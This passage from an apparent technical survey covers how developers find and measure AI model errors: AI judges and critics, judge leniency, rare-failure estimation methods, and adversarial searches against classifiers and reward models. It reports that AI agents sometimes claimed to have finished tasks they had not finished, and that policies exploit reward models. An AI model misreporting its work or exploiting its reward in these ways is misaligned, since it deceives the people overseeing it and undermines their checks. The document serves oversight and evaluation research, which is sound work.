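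Other recent critics need less human labor. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) used simple rules to insert four types of error into answers about tables, then trained a small critic to find them. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) trained a strong model with a weaker model's critiques. It kept only relevant critiques that were followed by a correct revised answer from the strong model, so the method requires answers that a program or person can check.

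OpenAI suggested in 2024 that models might learn to insert realistic bugs themselves, but later attempts ran into problems. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), simple prompts led to superficial one-line bugs that taught the model little. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) found that a bug-writing model can drift toward unrealistic bugs when its only reward comes from unit tests, and used reference bugs to counteract this.

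Realistic errors may not be enough either. The artificial mistakes in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) covered nearly all the kinds of arithmetic error the models made naturally, but training on them did not teach the models to correct themselves. All three projects trained models to fix errors, so their results are only indirect evidence about critics, which only have to find errors.

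### Sending hard pairs to a stronger model

Developers can also send difficult cases to a stronger AI model instead of a person. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, paired a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much slower model that reasons before choosing an answer. They sent DeepSeek-R1 the pairs of answers with high uncertainty, a measure that reflects how unfamiliar a pair is compared with the reward model's training data. They did not simply send near-ties, because a stronger judge can add little when two answers are equally good.

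The table gives accuracy on two public benchmarks when the judge handled 42% to 44% of the pairs.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Most uncertain pairs to the judge | Same number of random pairs to the judge | All pairs to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty clearly beat choosing them at random. On RewardBench, it achieved most of the benefit of sending every pair to the stronger judge. On RM-Bench, where style is a misleading guide to quality, it still fell six points short of sending them all. The reward model was evidently confident about many pairs that the judge would have decided better.

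The benefit to a trained policy was less certain. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge. It was 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs and 28.5% when it decided about as many random ones. But when the judge decided a random 6% of pairs, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than without the judge. Since the judge was more accurate than the reward model, this drop probably reflects variation between training runs, which could also explain the 1.3-point advantage of choosing uncertain pairs over random ones.

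Xu and colleagues mention that the most uncertain pairs could go to human annotators instead. People's labels would then cover unfamiliar answers from the current policy.

### Whether AI judges approve too readily

Automatic checks can catch far more than people do, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands, but many AI judges are biased toward approval. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 records of AI agents using computers and phones. Three people labeled each record, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents had failed in 57% of the records.

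The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, caught 88.9% of the failures and accepted 91.1% of the successes. The least accurate, Qwen3-VL-30B, caught only 46.3% of the failures and accepted 99.8% of the successes. Across all the judges, wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, partly because there were more failures than successes, but most judges were also less accurate on failures than on successes.

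Judges did much worse on 284 hard cases, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 69.7% of the failures in these cases, and Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5%. In many of them, an agent had reported finishing a task it had not finished. Judges relied heavily on what the agent wrote. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5% to 7%.

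Suppose these two judges screened 10,000 outputs containing 20 errors, at the rates they achieved on the full set. Claude Opus 4.8 would flag about 18 errors and 888 correct outputs, so only 2% of the outputs people reviewed would be errors. Qwen3-VL-30B would flag about 9 errors and 20 correct outputs, so 32% would be errors. The lenient judge's queue would look much more efficient, but people would never see 11 of the 20 errors.

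AI judges have also approved faulty work in other tasks. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) studied AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high school students. Judges recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. For three of the best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of mistakes were approvals of wrong answers. In one example from *QEDBENCH* (2026), nearly every leading judge gave 0.9 out of 1.0 to "proofs" that used invented algebra to support a false statement.

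Not every judge is lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers caught about 97% of the incorrect ones but rejected 15% of the correct ones, often because they left out details. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a proof grader that gave too much credit about as often as too little. A developer should measure how often a judge accepts incorrect outputs and how often it rejects correct ones on the task at hand.

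The information given to an LLM judge can matter as much as the choice of model. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, created 416 faulty records of AI agents working with patient data, each with a correct counterpart. Each faulty record contained one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check. When six judges were given only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. When they were also given the agent's actions and the patient data, they flagged only 7% of the correct records. With this added information, they flagged faulty records 81 percentage points more often than correct ones, even when the error had not changed the final answer.

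Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the judges' overall performance, and it made them worse at noticing misreported clinical values. Together, the judges and a rule-based checker caught 97% of the planted errors. They would probably catch a smaller share in practice, because the checker's rules covered many of the kinds of mistake that Ghafouri had planted.

A judge may also detect an error without its finding ever reaching a person. In *Catching One in Five*, the ordering agent's judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 test conversations. The system's automatic gate flagged none of those conversations because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A developer should read a judge's comments before replacing it because it seems to miss errors.

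Adding more judges can help only a little, because judges often make the same errors. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a test in which three language models judged 84 cases that a cheaper judge had confidently gotten wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. A second judge that screens what the first one approved will probably approve many of the same errors, so an audit by people needs to include answers that every judge approved.

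### Flags alone or flags with a wider search

Government benefit programs face a similar problem, because staff can recheck only some cases before the money goes out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares three ways to choose those cases in SNAP, the US food assistance program. The study is a simulation in which no AI read any case files. It uses errors that government auditors had recorded and assumes that an AI would flag 80% of those visible in a file, and that one in five of its flags would be false.

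The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) whose payment errors were at least 6% of benefits, the level at which states will have to pay part of the cost.

| Method | Which cases staff check | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags only | cases with an AI flag | 19 of 27 |
| Risk model only | cases that a statistical model considers likely to contain errors | 25 of 27 |
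| Combined | flagged cases, then unflagged ones in order of risk | 26 of 27 |

Checking only flagged cases failed where too many errors left no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, staff had checked every flagged case while errors were still above the threshold. The risk model could identify cases with these hidden errors, but not what staff should look for in them. In the typical jurisdiction where the risk model alone and the combined method both succeeded, the risk model alone cost about seven times as much.

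Much of that saving follows from the assumptions that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of an unflagged case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. The results for flags alone also ranged from 14 jurisdictions to all 27, depending on what the AI could detect. SNAP errors are far more common than a good policy's errors, so four out of five flags could plausibly be right, compared with only one in twelve in the example with 218 flagged answers.

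The wider search was possible only because auditors had already examined a random sample of cases. They reread the files, interviewed recipients again and gathered new information, and the risk model learned from what they found. If they had examined only the cases an AI had flagged, the model would have had few examples of the unreported income that the AI missed.

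## Finding and counting failures too rare to meet by chance

If people check 1,000 outputs and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. Several recent methods measure much lower rates by making failures more common in the sample and correcting for the change. They have estimated rates of a few in 100,000 from about 1,000 labels, but they can be badly wrong about failures that the altered sample rarely contains. A developer can also search for failures to train on without knowing how common each one is, but the failures it finds may differ from those that users encounter.

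### What zero failures can rule out

If each output fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no cases of one kind of misbehavior in 2,800 runs. By the rule, the model could still misbehave in up to about 0.11% of runs.

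The rule assumes that raters catch every failure. If they catch only 60%, as estimated from planted errors, the limit for 1,000 outputs rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. Measuring a rate takes far more outputs than setting a limit on it. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value requires about 100 failures, or about 10 million outputs if one in 100,000 fails.

Even an accurate overall failure rate does not show which prompts cause failures. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested a small Qwen model on 5,694 prompts. The share of unsafe answers was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. A model trained on the five-answer results could partly predict which of the prompts that had not yet failed would fail later.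 The 10% it ranked as riskiest included 25% of the prompts that later failed.

An AI judge labeled these answers, and it agreed with a person on only 80% of a sample of 200. Repeated sampling gives a judge more chances to flag a safe answer by mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged just 0.1% of safe answers at random, 14% of prompts whose 150 answers were all safe would still get at least one flag. In the experiment, 16% of the prompts that had passed the first test got at least one flag, so some of these hidden failures may not be real.

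### Importance sampling, step by step

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from a distribution that is richer in failures, then weights each one to undo the change. The outputs might come from an earlier version of the policy, or from a version that the developer has steered toward the failure. Let p(y) be the probability that the policy writes output y, and q(y) the probability that the altered version does. The developer draws n outputs from the altered version, labels them, and calculates:

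estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(y)/q(y) over the failed outputs

Suppose the policy answers a question with a particular wrong date once in 1,000 times, and the altered version does so 20% of the time. In 1,000 draws from the altered version, about 200 answers have the wrong date. Each of these has a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, so the estimate is 200 × 0.005 / 1,000, or 0.1%, the true rate. The standard error is about 6% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 250,000 answers to reach the same precision.

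Now suppose the policy also gives an answer with an invented citation once in 1,000 times, but the altered version gives it only once in 10,000. The true failure rate is now 0.2%, and the citation answer has a weight of 10. That answer has a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws, which would leave the estimate near 0.1%. If it appears once, the estimate jumps to 1.1%, and that one answer accounts for more than 90% of it. The method is right on average, but a developer who runs it once will get an estimate that is far too low or far too high.

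*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. A partial remedy is to draw from a mixture of distributions, which *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes is also valid. If half of the draws come from the policy, no weight can exceed 2. This prevents the jump to 1.1%, but 58% of samples would still miss the citation answer.

Importance sampling can need far fewer outputs than ordinary sampling when it covers most failures well. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for most requests in a benchmark of harmful prompts, importance sampling with 1,000 outputs per request gave close to the same result as ordinary sampling with 10,000.

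Importance sampling should make human raters less reluctant to flag errors, since one answer in five is wrong in the altered sample. But a correct answer in the example has a weight of about 1.25, so one false alarm adds as much to the estimate as 250 real failures. An expert would therefore have to confirm every flag, as in a random audit.

### Choosing test items to label

*Active testing* applies the same kind of weighting to a fixed set of test items. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict the right answer to each item. The method tends to pick items where the surrogate's predictions suggest the tested model will do badly. If there are N items and an item has probability q of being picked next, its result gets a weight of roughly 1/(Nq). The exact formula also accounts for the method never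 picking an item twice.

Earlier versions retrained the surrogate as labels came in, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Berrada and colleagues instead gave the surrogate a few labeled examples in its prompt and left it unchanged. They tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on text classification. The labels already existed in public datasets, and many were made by people. With up to 400 labels, the squared error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random selection, which would need about 47% more labels to match it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to test a model ten times its size.

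Wrong labels caused the clearest failure, which occurred when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate helped test a model of the same size on sentences from film reviews. Of the 45 items on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabeled. The surrogate probably agreed with the tested model on these items and so gave them a low chance of selection, which meant each one had a large weight if selected. Removing the items with high losses solved the problem.

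These experiments estimated an average loss, so the savings may differ for a failure that occurs once in 500 answers. If the surrogate predicts a low loss for an invented citation, active testing has the same under-coverage problem as importance sampling.

### Amplifying a failure and extrapolating back

The method of Reichherzer and colleagues, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* (ALE), makes a failure more common by reversing the training that suppressed it. It requires the model from before that training and the model from after it. For every possible next token, ALE calculates:

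log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the trained model, and α = 0 gives the earlier one. Raising α above 0 moves further away from the trained model and should make the failure more common.

ALE generates outputs at several values of α and, without labeling them, measures how far they have moved from the earlier model's outputs. It uses these distances to choose a value of α where failures should be common but not close to 100% of outputs, and then labels a batch of 1,024 outputs. In the main example, a model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through timing. At α = 4.5, 124 of the 1,024 outputs were insecure.

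In this region, the logarithm of the failure rate rises almost in a straight line as α increases. ALE estimates the slope from the same 124 failures by calculating how fast the probability of each one changes with α and taking the average. It then follows the line back to the trained model:

estimated rate = rate in the batch × e^(−slope × distance)

The distance from 4.5 to −1 is 5.5. If the slope were 1.7, the estimate would be 0.121 × e^(−9.35), or about one in 95,000. A slope of 1.5 would triple that estimate, so a small error in the slope can change the result a lot.

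Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of outputs. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. The table compares ALE with importance sampling that uses extra labels to choose its distribution. A typical error of 1.36 means the estimate was too high or too low by a factor of 1.36.

| Task | Method | Typical error | Labels used in total |
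|---|---|---|---|
| Short expressions, 29 estimates | ALE | 1.36 | 14,300 |
| Short expressions, 29 estimates | Importance sampling | 1.19 | 56,100 |
| Whole functions, 12 estimates | ALE | 1.39 | 7,200 |
| Whole functions, 12 estimates | Importance sampling | 1.42 | 20,700 |

Some errors were far larger than typical. For one function with a failure rate of 0.012%, importance sampling gave an estimate below 2% of the true rate, because the amplified model wrote none of the programs that usually failed. For another, reweighting ALE's own batch gave 11 times the true rate, because a single rare failure dominated the estimate. ALE came within a third of the true rate in both cases, but elsewhere one of its estimates was five times too high and another was about an eighth of the true rate.

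A parser and executable tests supplied the labels, which left little room for labeling mistakes, but human raters would make more. If they wrongly flagged 2% of the correct outputs in the example with a slope of 1.7, the estimate would be about 4.4 times too high, mainly because the false alarms would flatten the slope.

The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code. A more basic limitation for human feedback is that ALE can amplify a failure only if training changed how often it occurs. If raters approved most invented citations, training may have barely changed how often the model invents them, in which case reversing it would not make them more common.

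### Following the suspicious beginnings

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the unaltered model. They pause generation at intervals, group similar partial answers, and divide the sampling effort evenly among the groups.

Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 1%, and two of them look suspicious. The method copies those two until there are 50 and keeps 50 of the other 98, drawn at random. The suspicious group still has a total weight of 2%, so each copy in it has a weight of 0.04%. The model then continues each answer separately. If five of the suspicious copies fail and no other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. The estimate is right on average however the developer groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it very noisy.

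Liu and colleagues had a tiny story-writing model continue a prompt, and a classifier labeled the stories as toxic or not. Direct sampling of about a million stories gave a toxicity rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The best version of their method grouped stories first by the model's internal activations and later by toxicity score. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, it gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000. Only 2.9% of the runs found no toxic stories, compared with an expected 84% for direct sampling with the same number of samples.

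Individual runs were still unreliable, with a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. The method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Two other methods, based on importance sampling, had standard deviations of 3.7 and 4.3, both higher than the 2.9 expected from direct sampling. The reference rate is also imprecise because it is based on about 13 toxic stories.

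A clearer advantage is that the developer can reuse the outputs if the definition of a failure changes. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold on another prompt, the new method's estimates stayed within a few percent of the reference in most versions. The two competing methods had concentrated on the most toxic stories, and their estimates were about 60% too low at the lowest threshold.

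No estimator is best for every purpose. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several on small models, using a particular next token as the "failure", which needed no judge. Some often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. Others tended to overestimate, so they did worse when errors in both directions counted equally but better when missing a danger counted much more than a false warning.

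### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

A developer may have 500 answers labeled by people and thousands labeled only by an AI judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate from both sets. The judge also labels the answers that people labeled, which shows how often it agrees with them. The method estimates the failure rate and the judge's catch and false alarm rates together, choosing the values that make all the observed labels most likely, whereas Rogan and Gladen's correction uses catch and false alarm rates estimated beforehand. It also restricts each of the judge's two rates to a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels, which prevents implausible estimates when those labels are scarce.

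On public datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, these limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that did not use them. Treating answers separately according to the judge's confidence increased the reduction to as much as 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were few.

The judge's labels are much less useful when failures are rare. Suppose people label 500 answers, and a judge with a 90% catch rate and a 2% false alarm rate labels 10,000 more. By the paper's formulas for the version without limits on the judge's rates, the extra labels reduce the variance of the estimate by 75% if one answer in five is wrong, but by only 7% if one in 500 is. If the developer knew the judge's two rates exactly, the reduction at one in 500 would be 59%. These figures are rough, because at that error rate the 500 answers people label would contain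 only one error on average. As with Rogan and Gladen's correction, the estimate for rare failures depends heavily on the false alarm rate, so people still need to check many correct answers.

### Searching for failures to train on

A developer who wants training examples can look for failures by any means and doesn't need to weight them. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early attempt. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers retrained it on these examples. People labeled all the training and test data.

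The contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. With it, they needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the retrained one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Training on the failures they found therefore about doubled the time needed to find a new one.

The classifier showed no sign of improvement on ordinary text. Among about 100,000 randomly sampled continuations, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. With so few misses, the test could not have detected a moderate improvement. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later called the tone of the original announcement too positive. A researcher using the tool had needed only about 40 minutes to get a sentence about exploding eyes past the classifier.

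Later projects automated the search and aimed it at reward models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. They found that leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. They then added about 1,000 pairs per round to the training data, each with an ordinary answer labeled as better than an adversarial one. After two rounds the attack stopped working, and policies could train for three times as many steps before they began to exploit the reward model.

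Nobody labeled those pairs. The method instead assumes that an answer is bad if the two reward models disagree strongly about it, and people and AI judges checked that assumption only when evaluating the attacks. In a simulation, disagreement between reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with quality for answers found by the attack, but only −0.05 for ordinary answers. The method is therefore good at finding bizarre answers but probably poor at finding plausible mistakes.

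Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also search for good answers that a reward model wrongly scores low. They guide a well-behaved policy toward low scores and a deliberately misaligned one toward high scores, assuming that the first still writes good answers and the second still writes bad ones. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 checked samples of the results. Retraining made the reward model more resistant to changes such as misspelled harmful words, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

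### How found failures can mislead a reward model

People searching for failures find the kinds that their methods and incentives favor. Redwood Research's contractors had to get the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury, so most of their examples were borderline. Many contractors also reused simple tricks. Redwood suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of these examples, which would give little protection against other failures.

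Studies of question answering found a similar trade-off. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned people to write questions either normally or to fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on varied tests from other sources. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) followed data collection for 20 rounds. Ordinary questions were more useful at first, but adversarial ones were more useful in the long run, especially when the researchers updated the model after each round. Frequent updates stop old tricks from working, so people have to look for other weaknesses.

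A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from many similar failures found by search. Suppose 510 of 10,000 ordinary answers mention an exact date, and ten of those dates, or about 2%, are wrong. If the developer adds 1,000 answers with wrong dates found by search, about 67% of the answers with dates are now wrong. A reward model that can't check dates may learn to penalize every answer that contains one, and the policy will learn to leave dates out.

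Importance weights would restore the true proportions but remove most of the benefit. In the earlier example, 200 wrong dates with a weight of 0.005 each would together count as much as one ordinary answer, so the reward model would hardly learn from them. Pairing each wrong answer with a corrected copy works better. Both answers then contain a date, so the reward model can't separate them by penalizing dates in general. Someone still has to find the right date, and a reward model without the relevant knowledge may only memorize the corrections.
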